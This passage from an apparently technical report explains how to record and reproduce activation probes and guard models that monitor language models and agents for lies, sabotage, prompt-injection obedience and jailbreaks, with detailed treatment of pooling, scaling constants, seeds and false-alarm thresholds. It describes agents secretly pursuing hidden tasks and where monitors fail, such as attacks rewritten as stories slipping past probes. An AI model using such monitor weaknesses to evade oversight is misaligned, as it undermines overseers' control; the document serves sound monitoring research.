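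The best token position to read depends on where the evidence appears in the text. On real conversations, Bajwa and Poesio's best high-stakes probe averaged the scores of all unmasked tokens and had an AUROC of 0.774, compared with 0.687 for the better of two last-token probes. For sycophancy, a last-token probe was best, with an AUROC of 0.879, because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in their final word.

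"The last response token" is ambiguous too. Von Klinski and colleagues' new probe reads the marker that ends the turn, while the single-token probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues read the token before it. Von Klinski and colleagues also adapted an older truth probe by putting its training statements in a chat format and reading the end-of-turn marker instead of the statement's last token. The adapted probe's AUROC on role-play lies rose from 0.628 to 0.899, though the new format may account for part of the gain. Verdicts from probes that read generated text also change more often between runs than verdicts from probes that read the prompt.

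For an agent, the useful position to read is often just before an action, while software can still block it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes reading activations each time an agent decides whether to use a tool, then allowing the call, blocking it or sending it for review. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) tests such early readings on a Qwen agent in tasks based on AgentDojo. Its probe flagged all 141 unsafe actions before the step in which they happened.

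A probe can flag an attack in the agent's input without detecting whether the agent will obey it, so this result is less impressive than it looks. When trained and tested only on attacked cases, 141 unsafe and 99 safe, the better of two probes had an AUROC of 0.853, while the same type of classifier had 0.855 using the visible text. At the action step, a simple rule that checked the tool's name was perfect, because the call was already visible. A record should therefore state how many steps before the action the probe reads, and whether the harmless test cases include attacks that failed.

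Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after each tool call, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and compare the probe's scores for the prepared answers "Yes." and "No." The question's wording is part of the reading position because it can affect the results. In one of their tests, changing the question altered AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by at most 0.06 on those with 9 billion parameters or more. Since the question comes after the call, operators who want to prevent the action would have to delay executing the call until the score arrives.

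### What padding and truncation change

Some libraries process a batch as rows of equal length and fill the shorter rows with padding tokens, on the left or the right. Suppose a request has six tokens, each with a score of 1, and the library adds four padding tokens, each with a score of −2. If the probe averages all ten, the request scores −0.2, whereas it would score 1 if processed alone. Its verdict would therefore depend on the length of the other requests in the batch.

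Truncation shortens requests that exceed a maximum length. If the limit is 4,096 tokens and a request has 5,000, cutting the end removes the last 904, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Cutting the beginning usually removes the system prompt.

| Position | What padding can do | What truncation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | With padding on the right, the last entry in the row is a padding token | Cutting the end puts a token from the middle of the request in its place |
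| Every token | Padding changes the average and may supply the highest score | Harmful text in the part that was cut gets no score |
| Response tokens | With padding on the left, the response starts later than the prompt's length suggests | A long prompt may leave no response tokens, and their average is "not a number" |
| Just before an action | One shared position for the whole batch is wrong for most of the agents in it | Cutting the end removes the decision, and cutting the beginning removes the user's task |

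Default settings can hide these choices. In LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.embeddings module*, a function for extracting activations has settings for layer, averaging and padding. By default it takes the last layer and ignores padding. A recipe that gives only the function's name depends on these defaults staying the same in later versions.

Chat templates can also shorten a conversation. The Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 templates remove the model's earlier reasoning by default, while Kimi K3's keeps it, so "all tokens so far" covers different text depending on the template. Developers should record the maximum length, which side the software pads and truncates, the mask, and what the detector does if the token it needs is missing. The reference inputs should include a request longer than the limit, and a short request that users score both alone and in a batch with a long one.

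## The probe algorithm and its training procedure

A probe's algorithm turns activations into a score. Names such as "linear probe" and "attention probe" identify the general form of the calculation but leave out constants that can change the result. To retrain the probe, a second team also needs the developers' training settings.

### Five algorithms

The simplest probe uses the difference of class means. Developers average the activations of the harmful examples (μ₁) and of the harmless ones (μ₀), and score a new activation h as s = (μ₁ − μ₀)·h. This requires no search or random seed, but the scores can be on any scale, so the probe needs its own threshold. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several kinds of lie detector at a threshold of 0.5. On one dataset, the difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and caught no lies, while logistic regression had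 an AUROC of 0.64 and caught 96%. The two probes ranked the answers about equally well, so the first probably caught no lies because 0.5 was the wrong threshold for its scores.

Logistic regression also uses a weighted sum, s = w·h + b, but searches for the w and b that minimise

(1/N) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

over N examples, where yᵢ is +1 for a harmful example and −1 for a harmless one. A harmful example with a score of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum, and one with a score of −3 adds about 3.05. The last term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The Python library scikit-learn replaces λ with a setting called C, where λ = 1/(CN). With C = 1, λ is 0.01 for 100 examples and 0.001 for 1,000, so C alone doesn't tell a reader how strong the penalty was.

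A small neural network adds an intermediate step and computes s = w₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 256 intermediate values and activations of length 4,096, this probe has 1,049,089 learned numbers, compared with 4,097 for logistic regression.

For a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the token scores, but for a neural network it usually doesn't. For example, if two tokens have the values −1 and 3, applying ReLU to their average gives 1, but averaging after ReLU gives 1.5. Kramár and colleagues describe a network that acts on the pooled activation, but their formula averages the network's outputs over the tokens, so a reader can't tell which order they used.

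An attention probe learns two vectors. The first, v, scores each token, and the second, q, determines how much each token counts:

s = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

Suppose two tokens have v-scores of 3 and −1, and q-scores of 0 and 2. Their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, so the pooled score is −0.52, whereas the plain average of the v-scores is 1. In a real example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" had a high v-score, but q gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes.

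The fifth algorithm, the maximum of rolling means, scores each token with a linear probe, averages the scores in every window of T consecutive tokens, and keeps the highest average.

| Algorithm | Learned numbers | Fixed settings needed to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | μ₁ and μ₀, or only their difference | Cut-off, and whether the difference was rescaled to length 1 |
| Logistic regression | w, b | Scaling constants, pooling rule |
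| Small neural network | W₁, b₁, w₂, b₂ | Scaling constants, type of intermediate function, whether pooling comes before or after the network |
| Attention probe | q, v and any bias | Number of q–v pairs, mask, any network applied first |
| Maximum of rolling means | w, b | Window length T, rule for requests shorter than T |

### The scaling constants of the FIBS probes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes for lies and sabotage on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts that they released in October 2026 together with the trained probes. Their simplest detector consists of six logistic regressions, one for each of the six depths listed earlier. Each has its own weights, and its score is

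s = w·h/κ + b.

The constant κ is the root-mean-square length of that layer's activations over 512 training rows. For three activations with lengths of 30, 40 and 50, it would be √((900 + 1,600 + 2,500)/3), or 40.8, whereas the ordinary average is 40. κ isn't part of w or b, and training doesn't change it. The paper's count of 24,582 trainable numbers in the six probes for the largest Qwen model in the study excludes the six values of κ. A release has to include these values or identify the 512 rows so that others can recompute κ.

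In the earlier example with w = (2, −1), each number in the activation had its own scaling constants, and losing them changed the order of the requests. Losing a single κ leaves the order within one layer unchanged, so the fault doesn't change that layer's AUROC and can't be detected from it.

The fault can still disable the complete detector, which compares the scores for the prepared answers "No." and "Yes." to the question added after an agent's action. At each layer, the detector applies the sigmoid to both scores and subtracts the "Yes." result from the "No." result. It then averages these differences over the layers. Suppose κ is 50, b is −1, and w·h is 100 for "No." and 20 for "Yes." The scores are 1 and −0.6, their sigmoids are 0.73 and 0.35, and the difference is 0.38. Without κ, the scores are 99 and 19. Both sigmoids are then almost exactly 1, so the difference is effectively zero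 and no longer gives evidence of a lie.

The other FIBS probes scale activations differently. The axial probe, a small transformer that compares activations across tokens and layers, subtracts the average training activation and then divides by a constant. On the same Qwen model, this scaling uses 24,582 fixed numbers, which is also the number of trainable parameters in the linear probes. The EFC probe, which uses averages and covariances of compressed activations, divides each activation by its own root mean square. It therefore needs no scaling constants from the training data, but it has other fixed settings, such as a shrinkage of 0.1 for the covariances. Hollinsworth and colleagues adapted the EFC probe from a Goodfire library that isn't public, and they promise to release their version. Until then, other teams depend on the formulas and constants in the paper.

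### How pooling changes the verdict

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the pooled score is above 1, and two requests have these token scores:

- Request A: −1, −1, −1, 4, −1, −1, −1, −1
- Request B: −1, −1, −1, 2, 2, 2, −1, −1

Request A might be a harmless question with one alarming word, and request B might contain a short harmful passage.

| Pooling rule | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
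| Mean of all tokens | −0.38, no alarm | 0.13, no alarm |
| Maximum | 4, alarm | 2, alarm |
| Maximum of rolling means, T = 3 | 0.67, no alarm | 2, alarm |

The rolling mean gives the desired result on both requests only if the window is suitable. With T = 5, request B scores 0.8 and raises no alarm. McKenzie and colleagues use a window of 40 tokens, and Kramár and colleagues use 10 for a version that adds attention weights. A 30-token request is too short to fill a 40-token window, so the release also has to specify how the code handles requests shorter than the window.

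In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) attribute many false alarms to probes that rely on a few high-scoring tokens, since harmless biology questions share many terms with dangerous ones. Their probe averages scores over windows of 16 tokens, and in training it uses the mean of the eight highest-scoring windows. They also penalise uneven window scores, but only in harmless examples. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 35.55% more harmful cases than strong earlier probes for live monitoring. The probe is still linear, so most of this gain probably comes from the pooling and the penalty. On the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, however, it was only slightly better than the method it builds on, and it trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4%.

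Developers sometimes pool token scores differently in training and in use. Kramár et al. train their moving-average probe with mean pooling and introduce the moving average only when they run it. He et al. also add a moving average only when running their probe, but they give the newest score a weight of 0.1, whereas Kramár et al. use 0.5. For request B, a moving average that starts from zero peaks at 1.64 with a weight of 0.5 and at 0.34 with a weight of 0.1, and only the first raises an alarm. A release therefore needs to include the pooling rules for both training and use, with their constants.

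### Training settings

The table shows the settings for the linear FIBS probes, as an example of what a training record should contain.

| Setting | Linear FIBS probes |
|---|---|
| Loss | Binary cross-entropy (the logistic loss above, without the penalty) |
| Class balance | Equal numbers of true and false statements |
| Optimizer | AdamW, batches of 32, 20 warm-up steps, gradients limited to a length of 1 |
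| Learning rate | 0.005, constant |
| Regularization | Weight decay of 0, after trying 0 and 0.1 |
| Search | 16 combinations, compared by their loss on 5,000 validation rows |
| Stopping rule | At most six passes through the data, ending when validation loss has not improved for one pass; the best checkpoint is kept |
| Seed | 0, for the order of the data and the starting weights |

A full record would add the versions of Python, the training library and the GPU software, and the type of GPU.

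Class balance shifts a detector's scores. If 5% of the training examples are harmful, developers can weight each harmful example 19 times as heavily as a harmless one, so that both classes count equally. In a well-fitted logistic regression, this adds about ln 19, or 2.9, to every score. A request that scored −2 would score about 0.9, and its sigmoid would rise from 0.12 to 0.72. Garg and colleagues use class weights in their loss, so retraining their detector without the weights would probably change its false-positive rate at the same threshold.

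AdamW's weight decay shrinks the weights a little at each step. Like the penalty in the formula above, it discourages large weights, but Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that the two aren't equivalent. A record that contains only "regularization 0.1" is therefore ambiguous.

Reporting the range of a search can reveal problems that the winning settings alone would not. The FIBS paper reports its range, and all four kinds of probe did best at the highest learning rate tried. For the linear probes, validation loss fell from 0.620 to 0.499, 0.442 and 0.339 as the rate increased, so a higher rate might have worked better. The search trained each probe for only one pass through the data, and longer final training may have closed some of the gap.

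The team searched for the best probe settings using activations from one Qwen model, then reused those settings for every other model. They checked this choice on two other large models and found it justified in seven of eight cases. The exception was the small neural network on Kimi K3, where the reused settings gave a validation AUROC of 0.917 and the best settings for that model gave 0.946. The release should therefore name the model used to tune the settings.

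Probes described as a "separate fit for each layer" can still depend on one another. The six linear probes share the limit on gradient size and stop at the same checkpoint, which the team chose using the probes' average validation loss. Someone who retrained the probe for only one layer with the same settings would probably get slightly different weights.

### Random seeds

A random seed can control the data split, the order of the examples and the starting weights. If a team repeats the training with the same seed, software and hardware, it should ideally get the same weights. A match shows that the recipe is complete enough to follow on that system. It doesn't show whether the method works reliably, because a run that did well by chance would also repeat exactly.

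Developers have to change the seed to find out how much the result depends on chance, and the effect varies a lot. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), a study of models trained on the board game Othello, refitting a linear probe with six to ten seeds changed its performance score by at most 0.0007. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which tests probes for correct answers, reports that AUROC had a standard deviation below 0.02 across three seeds for 10 of 11 models. But when the probes were applied to a different dataset, the standard deviation was about 0.20 for two of the models. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* also finds more variation when the test data differ more from the training data.

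Three seeds are usually too few to estimate a false-positive rate. For Garg and colleagues' detector, the standard deviation of that rate across three seeds was 2.8 percentage points. If the rate is roughly normally distributed across seeds, the 95% confidence interval for its average extends 7.0 points on either side. With the same standard deviation, it would extend 3.5 points with five seeds and 2.0 points with ten.

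*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction. The advice comes from control experiments that switched off random parts of language models, not from probes. In one experiment, the reported seed gave 36%, while eight other seeds averaged 8%. Five seeds are a sensible minimum for probes too, and ten are better when measuring false-positive rates or testing on unfamiliar data. Training a probe on stored activations usually takes little compute, so developers have little reason to use fewer.

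The extra runs can also produce a better detector. Kramár and colleagues found that probes, especially non-linear ones, varied considerably with their starting weights. They trained probes with many seeds and selected among them using validation data, which also improved test results. A recipe that uses this method has to include the number of seeds, the selection rule and the results of the other runs. Without these details, a second team that trains only one probe will probably get a worse result and may wrongly conclude that it made a mistake.

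In the procedure described in EleutherAI's post *attention probes*, q starts at zero and v starts with random values. All tokens therefore have equal weight at first, so the attention probe begins as a mean probe and may remain close to one if training stops early.

### Simple and complex probes compared

Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of lies and tested them on four other datasets. One of their more complex probes is quadratic, meaning it also uses products of pairs of numbers in the activation. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four datasets. The results for Mistral Small 3.1 combine two layers, and those for Gemma 2 27B combine raw activations with sparse-autoencoder features.

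| Probe | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Quadratic probe | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Logistic regression on a follow-up question | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| The same, trained on half of each test dataset | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The quadratic probe is worse than logistic regression on Mistral and better on Gemma. Nearly all of its lead on Gemma comes from one dataset, in which models deny having dangerous knowledge. Logistic regression scored 0.35 and 0.31 there, which is worse than guessing, and the quadratic probe scored 0.54 and 0.48, which is about as good as guessing. That improvement is no use for detecting lies. The paper has no significance tests.

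The last two rows use the same algorithm at the same token position and differ only in their training data. Changing the data raised the average from 0.41 to 0.93 on Mistral and from 0.50 to 0.77 on Gemma. In this experiment, suitable training data mattered far more than a more complex probe. The higher figures are an upper limit, because labelled examples from the exact setting in which a detector will run are rarely available.

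McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of pooling over three seeds. The attention probe was best overall, but only slightly better than the mean probe and a softmax probe, which gives higher-scoring tokens more weight. On the final test data, the softmax probe did slightly better than the attention probe. With little training data, the mean probe was the best of the three. The mean probably worked well because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it.

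The FIBS results are more favourable to complex probes. On validation data, the linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925 and the axial probe had 0.998. The gap was smaller on SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly work on a second task. On most of the larger models, all four kinds of probe had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where the axial and EFC probes had 0.98 and the linear probes had 0.89. But at an FPR of 1%, the linear probes detected more of the secret work on Nemotron-3 Ultra than any other kind of probe.

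The probes in these comparisons also differ in how much text they read, as well as in complexity. The axial and EFC probes read all tokens in the final user and assistant turns, while the linear probes read only one token. To show that a complex algorithm is worthwhile, developers should train a logistic regression on the same data, layers and tokens, tune it as carefully, and publish both results. If the difference is small, the linear probe is the better choice for a release because it has fewer settings that another team could get wrong.

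### What to record for a guard model

A guard model reads text, so it has no probe layer, pooling rule or scaling constants. Other fields replace them.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Policy text | The full definition of what the model should flag, with its version |
| Prompt template | The exact instructions, and where the conversation goes |
| Output tokens scored | The tokens or phrases compared, or the rule for reading a verdict from the answer |
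| Decoding settings | Temperature, length limit, whether reasoning is on, number of answers sampled |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Whether they count as an alarm, count as no alarm or lead to a second attempt |

McKenzie and colleagues give their prompted guard models two possible continuations, one saying that the conversation is high-stakes and the other that it is low-stakes, and compare the likelihoods the model assigns to them. If the log-likelihoods are −2 and −4, the high-stakes score is e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 0.88. Sampling temperature doesn't affect the score because the model doesn't generate an answer, but the exact wording of both continuations does.

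They tried four prompt templates for each model, and the choice had a large effect on the smaller models. None of the templates defines "high-stakes", so what counts as high-stakes depends on the guard model. They chose the templates using an earlier version of the data, and some were no longer the best on the final version. Kramár and colleagues saw no significant improvement from eight alternative prompts for Gemini. Prompt wording may matter less for stronger models, but developers still have to publish it so that others can rerun the classifier.

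Refusals can determine whether a guard model is usable. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to rate agents' steps for suspicious behaviour from 0 to 100. Claude refused or its provider blocked the request on 4.8% of the largest Qwen agent's harmless steps. The team gave all of these steps the highest suspicion score, so no threshold could bring the false positive rate down to 1%. Treating refused and blocked requests as harmless would remove these false alarms, but the guard would then miss every harmful step that it didn't rate.

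A release of a fine-tuned guard model also needs the retrained weights and the training settings listed for probes. If developers train only an adapter, they should record its settings too. He and colleagues, for example, used adapters of rank 32 on all linear layers. McKenzie and colleagues saw substantial variation between seeds in their fine-tuned models. They also found that Gemma 3 12B was very sensitive to gradient accumulation, the number of batches combined before each weight update. On one development dataset, the model's AUROC was about 0.9 with 4 batches and below 0.7 with 128.

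## How the alarm threshold is set and recorded

If a release records its threshold only as "0.5", a second team can apply that threshold to its own scores, but it can't judge whether 0.5 was a good choice or choose a new threshold if the scores shift. For that, the team would need to know how many false alarms the developers were prepared to accept, what they counted as one false alarm, and which harmless cases they checked.

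The release should contain the whole threshold policy, meaning the rule, data and error budget used to set the threshold. The table shows the policy for the main activation monitor that Gao tested on AgentDojo.

| Field | Entry for AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| Alarm unit | One attack case, covering ten planned attempts at the same task |
| Error budget | False alarms in at most 10% of cases |
| Calibration set | 100 cases with at least one harmless attempt, from tasks that appear in neither the training nor the test data |
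| Selection rule | The fifth-highest calibration score, found with the ranking rule described below |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Ties | A score equal to the threshold raises no alarm |
| Action | None, because Gao only recorded the alarms |

The record should also state whether the alarm fires above or below the threshold. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a probe that scores texts for compliance with written rules, with higher scores for more compliant texts. The guard models in their comparison give higher scores to less compliant texts. Someone who assumed that a high score always means danger would use the probe to flag compliant texts and miss violations.

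### How repeated chances add up

Suppose a detector scores each of an agent's actions separately, and 5% of harmless actions raise an alarm. If any alarm stops the agent, users care about the share of harmless tasks that get stopped, which can be much higher. Let p be the FPR per action. If the alarms are independent, a harmless task with n actions finishes without an alarm with probability (1 − p)^n, so the FPR per task is

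1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 5%, this gives 22.6% over five actions, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Gao's runs on ST-WebAgentBench, a test of web-browsing agents, had about 13 scored actions each, which would give 49%. Keeping the rate per task at 5% over ten actions would require a rate per action of about 0.5%.

Alarms within one task are rarely independent, since an alarming word near the start can raise the score of every later action. If the false positive rate (FPR) is p per action and each task has n actions, the FPR per task is lowest when a task with one false alarm has one on every action, which makes it p. It is highest when no task has more than one false alarm, which makes it np (or 100%, if np is larger). With p = 5% and n = 10, the FPR per task can be anything from 5% to 50%. Testing more individual actions doesn't narrow this range, because the rate per task depends on how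 the alarms cluster within tasks.

The solution is to calibrate on whole tasks. For each harmless task, developers take the highest score among its actions. The task raises an alarm exactly when this maximum is above the threshold, so a threshold set on the maxima controls the FPR per task however the alarms cluster. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026), a study of software that monitors surgery second by second, notes that a threshold set this way needs no further correction for repeated checks. But the guarantee doesn't extend to tasks longer than those in the calibration set. A detector calibrated on tasks with up to 20 actions has no known FPR for tasks with 200.

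Some units contain both harmless and harmful behaviour, so the record must include the rule for counting them. In 31 of Gao's 82 AgentDojo test cases, the agent obeyed the planted instruction in some attempts and not in others. Gao counts such a case in both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate, so it can be a false alarm because of one attempt and a detection because of another.

The number of attempts per unit also matters. Gao repeated the analysis with fewer attempts, setting a new threshold each time. At a budget of 10%, a monitor that read only the visible text had a false positive rate of 8.8% with one attempt per case and 20.0% with ten. The 8.8% comes from only 34 cases, so the difference is uncertain. Still, a company that runs each task once shouldn't adopt a threshold set for ten attempts.

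### Setting a threshold from ranked scores

Suppose developers have one score for each of 100 harmless units and want an FPR of at most 5%. If they set the threshold so that exactly five of the scores exceed it, there is a 62% chance that the true FPR is above 5%. The 100 units are only a sample, and if they happen to score lower than usual, the threshold will be too low.

Gao uses a rule with a safety margin, which statisticians worked out before anyone monitored language models:

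1. Sort the scores of the m harmless calibration units from highest to lowest.
2. Treat the score at each rank r as a possible threshold, with an alarm only for scores strictly above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true FPR at each of these thresholds.
4. Choose the largest r whose bound is within the budget. If no rank qualifies, set no threshold.

The bound doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. Each calibration score can be replaced with the share of all harmless units that would score higher, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 if there are no ties. The true FPR at rank r is then the r-th smallest of these m shares, which follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. The 95th percentile of that distribution is the upper bound at 95% confidence.

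For r = 1, the calculation is short. The true FPR at the highest calibration score exceeds the budget α only if none of the m units came from the top-scoring share α of harmless units. This happens with probability (1 − α)^m. For α = 5%, the probability is 5.1% with 58 units and 4.8% with 59, so 59 is the minimum for 95% confidence. For α = 10%, the minimum is 29. In general,

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

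where δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the budget, here 0.05.

For higher ranks, the true FPR exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m units came from the top share α. With m = 100 and α = 5%, the probability of this is 0.6% for r = 1, 3.7% for r = 2 and 11.8% for r = 3. Rank 2 is therefore the largest that qualifies, and the upper bound on its true FPR is 4.66%.

| Budget | Minimum harmless units, 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
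|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If the calibration set is too small, even a threshold at its highest score can't guarantee the false-alarm budget at the chosen confidence level. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates this limit for factory inspection. With 150 normal items, the smallest budget that can be guaranteed at 95% confidence is 1.98%. For a 1% budget, the confidence is only 77.9%.

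The table counts independent units, so ten attempts at the same task count as one. Developers need the minimum number of units in every group for which they promise a rate. On AgentDojo, with a false-alarm budget of 5%, the text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall but in 14.3% of those set in a Slack workspace. To promise 5% for Slack, developers would need at least 59 harmless Slack cases.

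The safety margin reduces detections. At rank 2 of 100, the true FPR averages about 2%, so the detector misses some harmful cases that it would catch at 5%. In Gao's test of the activation monitor on the refusal-prediction data, with a 10% budget, adding the margin lowered the FPR from 11.4% to 8.7% and the share of refusals caught from 81.3% to 77.8%. Losing 3.5 percentage points of detection seems reasonable for staying within the budget.

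*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a cruder bound, which adds √(log(2/δ)/(2m)) to the target rate. With 100 units (m = 100) and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this adds 13.6 percentage points, which is too much for a 5% budget. But the bound holds for all thresholds at once, so developers with thousands of harmless units could choose a threshold in some other way and still use the same data to bound its FPR.

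Ties matter when scores are coarse, such as a guard model's ratings from 0 to 100. Suppose one of 100 harmless units scores 95, ten score 90 and the rest score lower. If the threshold is the second-highest score, 90, an alarm for scores above 90 flags one unit, but an alarm for scores of 90 or more flags 11. Gao's bound holds only if the alarm requires a score above the threshold. Rounding the threshold down when saving it can also cause the tied units to be flagged, so the record should contain the full number.

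*E-valuator* (2025) applies the same ranking rule to the highest score in each agent run, and sets the threshold to infinity when there are too few calibration runs. The inequality in its appendix's minimum-sample condition appears to be reversed, so anyone implementing the method should check it.

### What happened on the test data

Gao applied the rule to activation monitors in four settings.

| Setting | Harmless calibration units | Budget | Rank | Upper bound | FPR on test | Target cases caught |
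|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 5% | 1 | 4.25% | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 10% | 3 | 8.84% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 5% | 12 | 4.85% | 1.8% | 71.9% |
| Refusals | 372 | 10% | 28 | 9.87% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 5% | 2 | 4.66% | 0% | 5.3% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 10% | 5 | 8.92% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 5% or 10% | None | None | No threshold | No threshold |

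On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicted whether a browser agent would fail at its task. It ranked cases fairly well (AUROC 0.874), but the rule set no threshold because there were only 23 harmless calibration units and a 10% budget needs at least 29. Software that stores this as an infinite threshold will show an FPR of zero, which looks like a success even though the detector could never have raised an alarm. The record should state that there is no threshold and what happens instead, such as sending every task to a reviewer.

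With a 10% false-alarm budget on AgentDojo, the activation monitor raised 14 false alarms in 75 cases. The text-based monitor and a monitor that combined both kinds of evidence did similarly, with 15 each (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the activation monitor would have raised about four false alarms on average, and the chance of 14 or more would have been 0.17%. The new tasks in the test, rather than chance, are therefore probably the reason for the extra false alarms.

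### Too little data, poor separation or a changed population

When a threshold doesn't work, the developer needs to know why, because each cause has a different remedy. On ST-WebAgentBench, there were too few independent harmless units to set a threshold. More units would have made a threshold possible, but the detector still might not have been useful.

The AgentDojo result at a 5% budget shows poor separation. The threshold was valid and raised no false alarms, but it caught only 2 of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, because most unsafe attempts scored no higher than the top harmless ones. More calibration data can move the threshold slightly, but separating the two groups requires a better probe or better training data. Gao later set aside a larger part of the refusal data for calibration, and detection remained poor.

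A threshold set on plenty of data can still fail when the population of prompts changes. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, allowing a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. They then measured the FPR on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. Across four language models, it was 12.4 to 19.8% for a linear probe and 11.6 to 27.2% for MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored examples. With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could explain rates only up to about 9%.

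Calibrating MTK on small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower FPR than calibrating it on equally small samples from Dolly, so the size of the calibration set wasn't the main problem. Dolly prompts received unusually low scores, perhaps partly because they were among the harmless examples the team had used to build both detectors. Developers should therefore take calibration data from the traffic the detector will monitor, rather than from the unused part of a training source.

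Correcting the threshold also showed that some of the probe's high detection rate had depended on a high false positive rate. On Llama 2, a threshold set on ToxicChat lowered the linear probe's false positive rate from 19.8% to 4.0%, but the average share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 95.4% to 70.5%.

A threshold that raises no false alarms in calibration can fail in the same way. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail that compares the text of AI agents' replies. Its thresholds flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies for either of two models. On new request templates and document formats, they flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies for one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 for the other (35.9%). If the new replies had been drawn independently from the same population as the calibration replies, zero alarms in 192 would have bounded the FPR at about 1.5%. Templates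 and formats changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

A detector can fail on a new population because its threshold no longer fits or because it poorly separates the cases it should flag from the rest. Developers can tell which by setting a new threshold on labelled cases from that population. If the detector then works well, only the threshold was wrong. *The Entanglement Wall* reports a case of both problems. With their thresholds unchanged, probes falsely blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, an existing test set, but 68.6 to 98.6% of harmless prompts written to closely resemble harmful ones. New thresholds chosen on matched pairs of these harmless and harmful prompts were not enough to fix this, leaving a cross-validated error of 23 to 33%.

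Sadhu and colleagues found that a probe's weights could be reused more successfully than its threshold. When they kept the threshold fixed across domains, their false-positive measure rose to 77 to 94%, so they recommend setting a new threshold for each domain. Updating the base model can also shift the scores, even if the requests stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after one such update.

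### Choosing a threshold by the cost of errors

The ranking rule controls false alarms and ignores missed cases. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold for Google's Gemini probes by weighing both. For each possible threshold, they calculated the error rates eᵢ on their validation datasets and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average,

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on "hard negatives", which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The team accepts an occasional alarm on a hard negative but wants almost none on ordinary traffic.

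The weights given to the false positive rate (FPR) and the rate of missed attacks imply a judgement about how common attacks are. Suppose a detector screens a million requests and one in 10,000 is an attack. One percentage point of FPR is then about 10,000 false alarms, while one percentage point of missed attacks is one attack. If a point of FPR counts ten times as much as a point of misses, one missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, the same weights would make a missed attack as bad as only about 100 false alarms. Developers should therefore record the assumed frequency of attacks alongside the weights.

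The choice of weights can have a large effect. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks. The table compares the two choices for the probe they selected.

| Error | Weight 1 for missed attacks | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Missed short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
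| Missed attacks in long prompts | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories by Gemini | 69.6% | 42.5% |

The team also used the weighted score to choose among random seeds, so some of the difference may come from a different seed. The weights also changed the ranking of classifiers. The probe had a higher weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash with a weight of 5, but a lower one with a weight of 1 (0.88% against 1.32%). A release should therefore list the separate error rates as well as the weighted total.

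Others can't repeat the selection from the published error weights alone. One table in the paper marks only short ordinary prompts and short attacks as validation data, while another also gives validation counts for long prompts, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. The calculation also probably includes a step that the formula doesn't show, because applying the weights of 50, 5 and 2 to the selected probe's nine published test error rates gives 4.2%, not the published 2.64%.

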